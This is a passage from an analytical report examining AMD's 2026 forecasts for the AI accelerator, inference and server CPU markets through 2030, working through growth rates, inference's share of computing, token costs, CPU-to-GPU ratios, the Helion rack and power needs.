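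AMD's results are also consistent with a year of fast market growth. Its data center revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). This is weaker evidence than Nvidia's figures because AMD's revenue includes CPUs and because a small supplier can double its sales by taking customers from a larger one.

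Accelerator sales in 2026 are therefore more likely to exceed $299 billion than to fall short of it, and Nvidia's full-year results in early 2027 should largely settle whether they did. Higher sales in 2026 would reduce the growth needed later. If the market reached $360 billion that year, it would have to grow 43% a year to reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. If it reached $400 billion, it would have to grow 39% a year.

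### AMD's record so far

In November 2025, Su said of the $500 billion forecast that AMD had been "closer to right than wrong", according to CRN Asia. On the evidence up to 2025, AMD was too cautious. That forecast implied a total market of about $118 billion in 2025, and the December 2023 forecast implied about $134 billion. Nvidia alone sold more than either amount. This comparison doesn't depend on AMD's estimate of the market, so a change in AMD's definitions can't explain the difference. The market also passed the $150 billion that AMD forecast in June 2023 about two years early.

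People who dismissed AMD's earlier forecasts as a chip seller's exaggeration were wrong, because the forecasts were too low. That is a good reason not to dismiss the new forecast just because it is large or AMD benefits from it. From $200 billion in 2025, the market needs to grow 41% a year to reach the $400 billion AMD forecast for 2027, or 36% a year to reach the $500 billion it forecast for 2028. Both rates are well below the growth AMD expected when it made those forecasts.

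But none of the seven forecasts has reached its end year. The oldest two are for 2027, and only the smaller of them has already come true. Su judged a forecast for 2028 three years early, during a boom. A slump in 2028 could still leave the market below $500 billion, even though every result so far has been ahead of the path to that figure.

The size of AMD's revisions also gives reason to doubt how well it can forecast the market. Su told analysts in August 2026 that the data center market was expanding "far more rapidly than we projected just six months ago", according to Benzinga's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Wall Street Is Underestimating Its AI Business* (2026). Between November 2025 and July 2026, AMD raised its forecast of accelerator sales in 2030 by about half or more. If good news could raise the estimate that much in eight months, bad news could presumably lower it as much. Reversing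 a 50% increase would bring the $1.5 trillion forecast down to $1 trillion.

AMD's forecasts have also tended to follow sales. The company raised them after demand had surprised it, and its base figure for the current year rose at the same time. Forecasts made this way will be too low while growth is speeding up and too high once it slows. AMD's record so far covers only a period when growth was speeding up.

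### Why early accuracy doesn't establish the later years

If the market grows 40% a year instead of the 49.6% Su's forecast requires, it will reach $280 billion in 2026 instead of $299 billion. That $19 billion gap is smaller than the uncertainty about 2025 sales, so nobody could tell from it which rate the market was growing at. By 2030, however, the market would be about $1.08 trillion, 28% below Su's forecast.

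Sales could also keep pace with the forecast for three years and then fall behind. If they reach $670 billion in 2028, as the steady path requires, and then grow 25% a year, the total for 2030 is about $1.05 trillion. AMD's forecast for 2030 would then be more than 40% too high.

AMD's best information about its customers covers the nearer years. Kovar reported that when an analyst asked in November 2026 whether customers would have the money and land for their planned deployments, Su answered that AMD had "good visibility into 2027" and knew which data centers its GPUs would go to. That is evidence about 2027, at least for AMD's part of the market. But on the steady path, the whole market would be $448 billion that year, less than a third of the forecast for 2030. For the remaining $1 trillion or so, AMD has to rely on expectations about demand that its customers can still revise.

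Accelerator sales are especially sensitive to such revisions because companies buy the chips to add to the stock they already have. If accelerators stay in use for five years, the chips in use at the end of 2029 would have cost about $2.6 trillion on the steady path. During 2030 owners would retire the $200 billion of chips they bought in 2025. Sales of $1.5 trillion that year would replace those chips and expand the stock, measured by what buyers paid for it, by about 50%. If owners expanded it by only 25%, they would buy about $855 billion of new chips. Sales would then fall 15% from 2029, even though the amount of AI computing would still be growing quickly.

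If owners replaced accelerators after three years instead of five, the same 25% expansion would require more purchases in 2030, about $980 billion, but that is still slightly less than in 2029. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so buyers could get considerably more computing without spending more.

Morgan described the danger for everyone building AI data centers as "You build it, and they don't come." But the forecast could fail even if the number of users kept growing. Sales would miss $1.5 trillion if buyers decided in 2030 that they needed 25% more computing instead of 50% more.

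## The claim that inference is 60% of the market

Su's 60% is most likely inference's share of the computing capacity in use in 2026. Applying it to her $1.5 trillion forecast for 2030 would give $900 billion of inference spending. If her total is right, the real amount would probably be higher, because AMD expects inference to keep growing faster than training.

The July keynote is the best guide to what Su meant. In it she said that, for the first time, "the world is using more AI compute to run models than ...", according to the transcript of *Advancing AI 2026*. AMD's slide showed inference at 40% of the total in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026. Accounts of the October speech disagree on whether 60% is a present or a future share, but the quotation from 张 (Zhang), which includes the word "now", matches the July estimate in number and year. The simplest explanation is that Su repeated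 her July estimate and said "market" where she had earlier said "capacity". Morgan had made the same switch in July, describing AMD's numbers as a split of the accelerator market.

### What share AMD's figures imply for 2030

AMD's July chart of the accelerator market divides each year from 2025 to 2030 into training and inference but doesn't label their shares. Morgan noted that a reader could derive the ratio of training revenue to inference revenue from AMD's charts. AMD hasn't given a figure, so the shares below are calculations, not AMD's forecast.

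Inference's share of capacity has grown by ten percentage points a year, but it can't keep that pace through 2030, when it would reach 100% and leave nothing for training. The ratio of inference to training is a better guide. Inference used two-thirds as much capacity as training in 2024, the same amount in 2025 and one and a half times as much in 2026, so the ratio has grown by half each year. At that rate, inference would use 7.6 times as much as training in 2030, or 88% of the total. That is probably too high, since few trends of this kind hold for four more years. Morgan recalled older projections that inference would eventually need three or four times the computing power of training, or 75% to 80% of the total.

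The next table shows what several inference shares would require. It assumes that buyers split $200 billion evenly between training and inference in 2025, and that the market reaches $1.5 trillion by 2030.

| Inference share of 2030 spending | Inference spending | Growth a year | Training spending | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $900 billion | 55% | $600 billion | 43% |
| 75% | $1,125 billion | 62% | $375 billion | 30% |
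| 80% | $1,200 billion | 64% | $300 billion | 25% |
| 88% | $1,320 billion | 68% | $180 billion | 12% |

In June 2025 Su expected inference to grow more than 80% a year, according to AMD's transcript (2025). Five years of 80% growth from $100 billion would bring inference alone to $1.9 trillion, more than the whole market she now forecasts. So either AMD expects that growth to slow well before 2030, or Su was talking about the amount of computing, which can grow faster than spending because chips improve.

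An outside projection also points to an inference share above 60%. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a paper on data centers in orbit, reproduces a forecast in which data center investment for training grows 1.22-fold a year. At that rate, $100 billion of training purchases in 2025 would become $270 billion in 2030. If AMD's $1.5 trillion total is right, the remaining $1.23 trillion, or 82%, would go to inference. The projection is in gigawatts and covers whole data centers, so it is only a rough guide to chip spending. The paper also compares the 1.22-fold growth with a 2.1-fold yearly rise in the power that frontier training uses, and infers that developers would train larger models but fewer of them.

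### Capacity in use and new purchases

A share of capacity is measured across all the accelerators now running, including those bought years ago, while a market forecast covers one year's purchases. When the share of inference is rising, its share of capacity can differ a lot from its share of that year's purchases.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity, half of it for inference, and a year later it has 200 units, with 60% for inference. Inference capacity has grown by 70 units, from 50 to 120, so inference accounts for 70% of the added capacity but only 60% of the total.

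If capacity grows by a factor *g* while the inference share goes from *a* to *b*, the inference share of the additions is (*bg* − *a*) / (*g* − 1). Faster growth brings the result closer to *b*, because the old chips make up less of the total. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute, reported that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the rise from 50% to 60% in AMD's figures means inference took 64% of the capacity added in 2026. The same calculation for 2025 gives 54%, close to the even split that the table above assumes.

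If inference took 60% of the capacity added each year from 2026 to 2030, its share of total capacity would stay at 60%. The $900 billion reading therefore implies that the shift toward inference stops as agents arrive, whereas Su argues that agents are speeding it up.

This arithmetic shows how the world's use of chips changes, which can differ from what buyers want the new chips for. A developer may use its newest accelerators for training and move older ones to inference. In the example, suppose owners switch 30 of the 50 old training units to inference. Inference then uses 80 old units and only 40 of the 100 new ones, while training gets the other 60. Inference still accounts for 60% of the world's capacity, but most of that year's purchases were for training. Even if AMD's 60% is exactly right, we can't tell from it which kind of work is driving sales.

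### How agents multiply inference

How much inference the world needs depends on the number of requests people make, the number of times each request calls a model, and the number of tokens in each call. More users make more requests. Reasoning models use more tokens per call because they write out intermediate work before they answer. A 300-token answer might follow 3,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never reads, so the model writes eleven times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone.

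Agents increase the number of calls, and Su said in July that one request leads to dozens. Agents also make each call longer because data from one step goes into the next, an executive explained at a June 2026 investor conference (transcript in AMD, 2026).

Suppose the programmer from earlier asks an agent to fix a program, and the job takes 20 calls. The first call contains 8,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each call the model writes 1,000 tokens, and the tool it uses, such as a test program, returns another 1,000. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each new call must include everything that came before.

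| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| 20 | 46,000 | 1,000 | 560,000 |

These sizes are assumed but realistic. For some of its comparisons with Nvidia, AMD modeled calls with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It tested a smaller accelerator with 1,024 tokens each way, which is closer to a single exchange with a chatbot. The repair uses about 270 times as many tokens as that exchange. If the agent hands parts of the job to three helper agents, each running a similar loop, the total exceeds two million tokens.

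The accelerators' work grows much less than the token count. Operators can avoid repeated calculations by caching, which means storing the results of processing earlier text. With perfect caching, the 20 calls require fresh work on only 47,000 tokens: the first 8,000, another 19,000 from the tools and the 20,000 that the model writes. That is about 23 times the chat exchange. Written tokens also take more accelerator time than read ones, because the model can read a long passage in parallel but writes one token at a time. The agent writes about 20 times as many tokens as the chatbot did.

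A multiple of 20 would still add greatly to demand if agents took over even a small part of what people now ask chatbots. But some agent jobs replace chats. If a programmer would otherwise have asked a chatbot ten questions about the fault, using the agent takes only about twice as much computing as answering those questions.

### How the 60% compares with other estimates

No outside estimate measures exactly what AMD measures, and most put inference lower. The earliest comes from Nvidia, whose chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in February 2024 that inference had generated about 40% of the company's data center revenue over the previous year. This is inference's share of sales, which tends to be higher than its share of capacity while that share is growing. The figure roughly matches AMD's 40% for 2024.

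*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, estimates that training "recently" took up nearly 70% of AI data center capacity and forecasts that the balance will shift over the next five to ten years. Different dates may explain most of the conflict with AMD's figures. Extending AMD's ratio back one year from 2024 gives training 69% in 2023, so an estimate from that time would agree with AMD's. But if the 70% describes 2026, one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

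*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on the design of data centers and power grids, states that inference uses less than half of the energy in AI computing. That could be true even if AMD is right, because inference chips sit idle between requests and their load falls when people sleep. If inference has 60% of the chips and they draw half of their full power on average, while training chips draw 80%, inference uses 48% of the energy. The paper expects inference to overtake training, arguing that only inference brings in revenue, so companies have to expand it to pay for training.

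The most detailed figures are for AI developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing and spending, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and other research computing in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%, which left $2.7 billion as the cost of running models for customers. Inference was therefore about 40% of Anthropic's computing bill, ten percentage points below AMD's worldwide figure for that year.

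The same Epoch AI comparison includes two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites spending data for three AI companies, probably the three in that comparison, at which research computing takes 40% to 52% of all operating expenses. At 52%, inference must take less than research computing, because inference, salaries and everything else together make up the remaining 48%.

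| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | its data center revenue | year to January 2024 | about 40% |
| *AI Sovereignty* | AI data center capacity | "recently" | just over 30% |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic's spending on computing | 2025 | about 40% |
| AMD | world AI computing capacity | 2025 | 50% |
| *From Barrier to Bridge* | energy used for AI computing | 2026 | under 50% |
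| AMD | world AI computing capacity | 2026 | 60% |

The developers' figures are weaker evidence against AMD than they seem, because these companies use only part of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used under half. If they used 45% and all divided it as Anthropic did, everyone else would have needed to devote 58% to inference for the world to reach AMD's 50%. They could easily have done so, since much of the rest belongs to cloud customers and to companies such as Meta and Google, which also use accelerators for inference when they rank videos and choose advertisements.

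Reaching 60% in 2026 is harder, because if the five developers had kept the same share and the same split, everyone else would need to be at 76% inference. The developers probably did shift toward inference as they gained customers, but there is no published breakdown for 2026 to confirm it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025, but doesn't divide it between research and serving customers.

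Even a single developer's total computing can be hard to estimate. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's in 2025 at anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's older GPUs. The world had about 17 million, according to Stanford HAI, so DeepMind could have had anywhere from 6% to 15% of the total. AMD hasn't published how it arrived at its 60% figure for inference.

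### Training that consists of running a model

The boundary between training and inference is unclear, and where a forecaster draws it can change the estimated inference share by more than the gap between AMD's estimate and those of its critics. The hardest case to classify is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model write many attempts at a problem, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.

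Suppose the model writes 64 attempts at a math problem, each 10,000 tokens long. The accelerators must produce 640,000 tokens, by the same process they would use for a paying customer, before they start adjusting the model. The purpose is training, but most of the work the chips do is inference. This kind of training uses a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

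Other research has the same problem. Epoch AI found that only a small fraction of a developer's research computing goes to the final training runs that produce its released models. The rest goes to experiments and to generating data, which a developer does by running a model. For MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, the final runs took about 12%, which Epoch AI considered close to OpenAI's ratio.

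The inference share depends heavily on what counts as inference. If that 12% applied to Anthropic's $4.1 billion, the final runs would have cost about $0.5 billion and other research $3.6 billion. If half of that other research spending paid for running models, and a forecaster counted it as inference, the inference share of Anthropic's computing would rise from 40% to 66%.

Agents that do research add another kind of inference with no outside customer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last, since a year of it would be about a 4,000-fold increase. But the growth is a reason to separate inference that customers pay for from inference a developer uses to build its next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report computing use in seven categories,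 including experiments, internal inference and outside deployment, and identifies sorting the uses as the main difficulty.

Company accounts can also distort estimates of inference's share. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. An estimate based only on OpenAI's own spending before then would miss the inference that cloud providers ran to serve its models.

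The same chips can also switch between uses. A developer can answer customers with a group of accelerators during the day and run experiments on it at night, and AMD sells Helios for both jobs. This makes the split harder to measure, but it also makes the $1.5 trillion less dependent on the split, because AMD earns the same from a rack however the customer uses it. The split matters mainly as evidence of how long the demand will last. Customers pay for ordinary inference, while a developer can cut its research computing, including the inference inside it, as soon as it runs short of money. A 60% share that included reinforcement learning and internal agents would therefore be weaker support for the forecast than 60% from paying users.

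### Rising tokens and falling costs

AMD's other evidence for inference is a 158-fold rise over two years in the number of tokens used worldwide each month, or about 12.6-fold a year (the square root of 158). Morgan traced the data to *State of the AI Economy*, a report by the research firm Exponential View, and noted that the data end in February 2026, so the 35 quadrillion tokens a month that Su cited in July was an estimate for February.

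Reports from hyperscalers suggest that growth of this size is possible, though rates vary widely between companies. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up almost 50-fold from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Microsoft reported a fivefold rise for the first quarter of 2025. Growth may also be slowing. Morgan guessed that the world total had passed 50 quadrillion by the end of July 2026, but it would have reached about 100 quadrillion if growth had continued at 12.6-fold a year.

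Meanwhile, AI has been getting cheaper almost exactly as fast as the number of tokens has grown. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, though Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Still, dividing the 12.6-fold growth in tokens by the 13-fold fall in cost might suggest that spending on inference should be falling slightly.

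That conclusion would be wrong, because the 13-fold fall in price applies to work of a fixed quality, and users keep moving to better models. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens in a year from the best model available, at $10 per million, for a total of $1,000. The next year it uses 1,260 million tokens, and a model as good as last year's best costs 77 cents per million. If the company uses only that model, it pays about $970. If it sends just 5% of its tokens to the new best model, also at $10 per million, it pays about $1,550. That is 55% more than the year before, a faster rise than AMD's forecast requires of the whole market in a year. If it sends 30% of its tokens to the new model, it pays about $4,460, roughly four and a half times what it paid the year before.

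The division also counts some savings twice. A newer model may reach the same score with fewer tokens, which lowers the cost of reaching that score. But the token count already reflects that saving, so only a fall in the price per token should offset the growth in tokens. The lower cost also causes some of the growth. An agent that needs half a million tokens to repair a program isn't worth using at $50 a job, but many companies would use it at $1.

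Chip sales depend on how many tokens a dollar of accelerators can produce. For inference purchases to grow 50% in a year while tokens grow 12.6-fold, that number has to rise 8.4-fold. AMD claims gains of roughly this size for its own products. It estimated in July that the MI455X produces 4 to 34 times as many tokens as its predecessor, the MI355X, depending on how fast each user needs the answer, and cuts the cost per token to as little as one-eighteenth. These are a vendor's best cases for one model, and most of the world's chips are older.

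For now, supply seems to be the tighter limit. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla concluded that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. This supports AMD's forecast for the next year or two, since buyers who can't get enough capacity have a reason to order more. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because several years of large orders would have added to the supply by then.

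Spending would level off if tokens per dollar of chips grew as fast as the number of tokens. If both grew fourfold a year, AI use would quadruple each year with no increase in the cost of inference. This could happen if users decided that cheaper models were good enough for most of their work. AMD has tested this on a security task with 1,488 queries, sending each query to whichever model handled it best, either a small one on AMD hardware or a leading commercial one. This cost $8.23 per user, compared with $14.39 for using the commercial model every time. The 43% saving assumes a perfect choice of model for each query, so a real system would save less. AMD presents the result as a reason to buy its accelerators, and a company without any would have to buy some to run the small model this way. But if most large users made the same choice, the world would need fewer accelerators for the same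 number of requests.

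## The forecast of a CPU market above $200 billion

Su's forecast for server CPUs depends heavily on AI agents. AMD expects CPUs for agents to make up more than half of the market in 2030, and it has raised its estimate almost fourfold since November 2025. CPU sales in 2026 have kept pace with the new forecast, but they are weak evidence for the later years, when most of the spending on agents would come.

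### The three increases

In November 2025, AMD forecast that the CPU market would reach about $60 billion in 2030. It had "updated" its forecast because it had seen AI begin to raise demand for CPUs that year, Su told investors in May 2026 (AMD, 2026). AMD doubled the figure to more than $120 billion on 5 May and raised it again to about $220 billion on 23 July, as Wang (2026) also reported in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*.

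These are probably the three increases in nine months that Su mentioned in October, since they span a little over eight months, from November to July. The nine months before her October speech include only two of them.

| Date | Growth a year | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 (general expectation) | under 10% | under $42 billion, calculated |
| November 2025 | about 18% | about $60 billion |
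| May 2026 | over 35% | over $120 billion |
| July 2026 | over 50% | about $220 billion |
| October 2026 | about 50% | over $200 billion |

The first row comes from 张 (Zhang), who wrote that a year before the October speech most people expected single-digit growth. Zhang put the market at about $20 billion then, below AMD's figure of $26 billion for 2025.

AMD's growth rates are consistent with its totals. Going from $26 billion to $220 billion in five years takes growth of 53% a year, and the November and May forecasts also work out if they start from $26 billion. The increase in the CPU forecast therefore comes from AMD expecting much faster growth, whereas a higher starting figure explains part of the rise in the accelerator forecast.

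Su said in May that AMD had based its estimate on customers' long-term forecasts and its own analysis of workloads. Eleven weeks later the estimate was more than 80% higher. Barclays considered the July increase aggressive, according to 李 (Li)'s *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU*. But before that increase, UBS had forecast $170 billion, which requires growth of 46% a year, so at least one outside forecast was already most of the way to AMD's present figure.

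### Three kinds of server

AMD's July slides (AMD, 2026) divide the market by what the CPUs do. General-purpose servers run websites, databases and business software. Host CPUs sit beside accelerators, schedule their work and supply them with data. Agentic CPUs run AI agents' programs and tools in "sandboxes", closed-off environments where an agent's code can't reach other users' files. Agents need this isolation because they may write faulty code or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

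The slides don't give an amount for each kind of CPU, but AMD's other statements allow an estimate. Su said in May that general-purpose sales were growing by a low double-digit percentage a year. At 12%, they would reach at most $46 billion in 2030, even if they made up the whole $26 billion market in 2025. Li reported that AMD expects agentic CPUs to take more than half of the total, or at least $110 billion. If they take exactly half and general-purpose sales reach $46 billion, about $64 billion remains for host CPUs.

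Without the agentic part, the market would reach about $110 billion, still more than four times its 2025 size. If the agentic part is half of what AMD expects, the market would reach $165 billion.

### What runs where in an agent's task

The program-repairing agent described earlier shows why AMD expects so much from this category. The steps below divide the work as AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) does.

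| Step | Processor |
|---|---|
| Check who is asking, open a sandbox and copy the program into it | agentic CPU |
| Collect the instructions and code and send them to the model | agentic CPU |
| Group the request with other users' requests and pass it to the GPU | host CPU |
| Read the text and write a change to the program | GPU |
| Check that the agent may edit the file, then edit it | agentic CPU |
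| Run the tests | agentic CPU |
| Add the error messages to the text and call the model again | agentic CPU |

The agent repeats all but the first step until the tests pass. A chatbot needs much less CPU work because its answer goes straight to the user.

The number of CPU cores this takes depends mostly on how long the tools run. A core is the part of a CPU that carries out a program, and a large server CPU has many. Suppose each call to the model takes 10 seconds and each round of tests takes 30. If a GPU can handle 50 calls at once, it can serve 200 agents, because at any moment 50 are waiting for the model and 150 are running tests. At one core per test, the tests need 150 cores. If each round of tests takes only 5 seconds, they need 25 cores.

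AMD's Helios has 64 CPU cores per GPU, and some of those are busy supplying the GPUs with data. So the slow tests would require separate CPU servers, though the fast ones might not. Many tools also use little CPU time. A web search, for example, mostly waits for another company's computers to reply. But faster GPUs raise the need for CPUs. If the GPU in the example handled twice as many calls, it would need 300 cores to keep up.

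### How many CPUs per accelerator

Lisa Su said in May that the usual ratio had been one CPU for every four or eight GPUs and was moving closer to one for one. She said that with enough agents, CPUs could outnumber GPUs. In Thomas (2026), *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described a similar change, from 16 accelerators per CPU to 4 and "eventually" 1. He presented this as the AI industry's expectation, so it isn't an independent measurement.

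AMD's CPU forecast could hold with fewer than one CPU per accelerator. If accelerators cost $40,000 on average in 2030, AMD's July forecast of $1.4 trillion implies sales of 35 million accelerators. The next table shows the size of the CPU market at different ratios of CPUs to accelerators, assuming an average server CPU price of $8,000 and including $46 billion of general-purpose CPU sales.

| Accelerators per CPU | CPUs for AI | Total CPU market |
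|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 million | $63 billion |
| 4 | 8.8 million | $116 billion |
| 1.6 | 21.9 million | $221 billion |
| 1 | 35 million | $326 billion |

At these assumed prices, the forecast requires about five CPUs for every eight accelerators. If CPUs cost $4,000, it would require about ten for every eight.

Counting chips can also mislead because server CPUs have different numbers of cores. AMD's largest "Venice" processor has 256 and Nvidia's Vera has 88. The 150 cores in the earlier example would equal about 0.6 of that Venice chip, or 1.7 Vera chips. A data center could exceed one CPU per GPU just by choosing CPUs with fewer cores.

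The table also shows how much the CPU forecast depends on the accelerator forecast. If the accelerator market reached only $1 trillion and the ratio stayed at 1.6, the CPU market would come to about $171 billion. In July's figures, CPU sales rise only from 13% of accelerator sales in 2025 to 16% in 2030, so AMD is predicting that CPU sales will grow slightly faster than the already fast-growing sales of accelerators. When an analyst asked in May whether the CPU growth would come at the expense of GPUs, Su called it "largely additive". But she also said that CPUs would take a larger part of each gigawatt of computing, which leaves less power for GPUs where electricity is the limit.

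### The Helion rack

AMD designed the Helion rack, which it introduced at the October summit, for this market. Other manufacturers build and sell it. According to *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* (박 [Park], 2026), the version for hyperscalers has only CPUs, with up to 32,768 cores, and connects to a separate system that runs the models. A second version for other companies puts CPUs and GPUs in one rack. Both versions include a router that sends each request to a suitable model.

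The CPU-only rack would hold 128 of the 256-core chips. A Helios rack has 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs, so it would need 54 more CPUs to have one for each GPU. Each CPU-only rack could therefore supply the extra CPUs for between two and three Helios racks.

Reports differ on some specifications. Thomas gave a maximum of 16 GPUs for the combined version, while Zhang gave 32. Udinmwen (2026) also gave 16 in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, so the lower number has better support. In November Kovar quoted Su giving a higher CPU count of up to 144 Venice processors, which would mean 36,864 cores. AMD may have enlarged the design, or the October figure may describe one of several layouts.

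AMD says Helion works with air or liquid cooling, but Udinmwen noted that AMD's slides don't give the rack's power use. AMD rates the 256-core chip at 400 watts, so 128 of them would draw about 51 kilowatts, not counting memory, networking and cooling.

The reports also conflict on when customers can buy Helion. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* gave a shipping date of 2027. Thomas and Park gave November 2026, as did 李 (Li, 2026) in *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架，兼顾纯CPU与GPU混合配置*. Zhang gave 26 November, which looks like a misreading of "November '26". According to Kovar, Su said on 3 November that the first systems would ship in the current quarter, which settled most of the conflict. The end of 2026 is therefore the best estimate for the first systems, though many customers may have to wait until 2027.

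### The cost of separating agents from models

Putting agents on their own racks can keep expensive GPUs busier, because a GPU doesn't have to wait while a test runs on the CPU beside it. But analysts told Thomas that the extra network traffic could complicate installation and reduce the savings. AMD similarly warned in May that agents stall if "networking is an afterthought". The company recommends fast networks between the racks, and the combined version of Helion avoids much of the traffic by keeping both kinds of chip together. AMD lists up to 102 terabits per second of network capacity for Helion, though Thomas noted that it hasn't explained how it calculated this figure.

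Agents that work with text send little data. The repair job described earlier involves about 560,000 tokens over 20 calls, or a little over two megabytes at four bytes per token. Sending a message across a data center takes well under a thousandth of a second, while the model takes several seconds to answer. The objection is stronger for agents that send video or large files. It is also stronger if operators store the model's saved calculations on the CPU racks, because these can take up thousands of times more space than the text. Even then, the buyer needs CPUs to run the tools, so the main risk is to sales of separate CPU racks like Helion.

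Software is a weaker point. Futurum Group wrote in July that AMD had measured the opportunity but lacked a system to decide where each part of an agent's work should run. Helion's router chooses between models, which is a smaller task. Without better software, buyers may leave many of their CPUs idle and then order fewer.

### Sales so far, in chips and in dollars

AMD's server CPU sales are growing faster than the market would need to grow to meet the forecast. They rose more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and AMD expected growth of more than 70% in the second. AMD expected growth of just over 80% in the third quarter, but according to Kovar, sales to cloud providers and to other companies both more than doubled.

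Some of this growth came from Intel's customers. If AMD's share of the market had risen from 40% to 46% while its sales doubled, the market would have grown 74%. A rough estimate of the market's size also fits the forecast. CPUs brought in at least half of AMD's $8.5 billion of data center revenue that quarter. With a 46% share, that implies a market of about $9 billion a quarter, or $37 billion a year. The path to $220 billion requires a market of about $40 billion in 2026, and sales were still rising.

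Higher prices explain part of the growth, though AMD says that part is small. Su told investors in May that prices had risen but that most of the growth came from selling more chips. AMD was passing on some of its higher costs. Hu, the finance chief, added that average prices were rising because newer CPUs have more cores.

Those two kinds of price increase have different effects. Suppose a company buys 100 CPUs with 128 cores for $8,000 each, and a year later buys 110 with 192 cores for $11,000 each. It spends 51% more and gets 65% more cores. The average price per chip rises 38%, but each core costs 8% less. The buyer paid more per chip but got more computing, so the 10% rise in the number of chips understates the growth in demand.

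Raising the price of the same CPU adds no computing, just as higher memory prices add none to accelerators. If CPU price increases average 10% a year until 2030, the amount of CPU computing sold would have to grow only 39% a year, instead of 53%, to meet the forecast. But competition could undo those increases once supply catches up.

CPUs were scarce in 2026. The Chinese news site that published Li's report on Helion said in a late-September headline that delivery times had stretched to 25 to 30 weeks. Long waits encourage customers to order early, or to order from two suppliers and cancel one of the orders later. AMD relies on customers' forecasts to make its own, so it could mistake some of these orders for lasting demand.

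### Intel, Nvidia and Arm

AMD and Intel make x86 processors, which run most existing server software. Their main competition comes from chips based on designs by the British company Arm. Nvidia's Vera is one, Arm sells its own, and several hyperscalers design others for themselves.

AMD aims for more than half of the server CPU market. It claims that Venice has up to 1.2 times Vera's performance per core and 2.2 times its performance per chip, but the two results are for different versions of Venice. The version with 2.2 times the performance has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, so each core does about three-quarters of the work of a Vera core when the whole chip is busy. AMD's claims about "agents per watt" are weaker still. According to its endnotes, AMD estimated the number of agents from the number of threads, the separate streams of work a CPU can handle. This favors AMD because Venice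 runs two threads on each core, which share the core's resources, while Arm's chip runs one.

Su told analysts in May that Arm chips have a place in data centers but suit a narrower range of jobs, and that hyperscalers with their own CPUs still buy many CPUs from other companies. Kovar reported that OpenAI picked AMD's EPYC processors as the host CPUs for its first custom accelerators, which supports Su's view for that use. Nvidia has an advantage in its own racks, where it can sell its Vera CPUs together with its GPUs.

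The size of the market depends little on whether AMD, Intel or Nvidia makes the sale. It depends more on how many of their own chips hyperscalers use, because those can cost much less. AMD's figure for 2025 may barely include these in-house chips, since sales by Intel and AMD already come to nearly $26 billion. Intel's data center and AI division took in about $17 billion that year, and AMD sold at least $8.5 billion of server CPUs.

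Suppose an in-house chip costs its owner $3,000 and replaces an $8,000 CPU. If hyperscalers replaced a quarter of the $110 billion of agentic CPUs this way, the 2030 market would be about $17 billion smaller, or $203 billion. If they replaced half, the market would be about $186 billion, and Su's forecast would be too high even if agents needed as many cores as AMD expects.

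## Whether enough chips, memory and power can be supplied

Electricity supply is the biggest physical obstacle to a $1.5 trillion accelerator market in 2030. Memory and chip packaging limit sales today, but manufacturers can expand both faster than builders and utilities can add powered data centers.

### From dollars to gigawatts

The price and power needs of AMD's Helios rack can be used to estimate how much electricity the forecast implies. *AMD Helios Rack System Challenges Nvidia With Microsoft Deployment*, a summary of a CNBC report, gives an estimated price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack. At that price, $1.5 trillion buys about 270,000 to 300,000 racks. A standard data center layout that Schneider Electric, a maker of power and cooling equipment, developed with AMD allows for 246 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The racks bought in 2030 alone could therefore draw 67 to 74 gigawatts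 (GW). New York State needs about 31 GW at its peak, according to Epoch AI.

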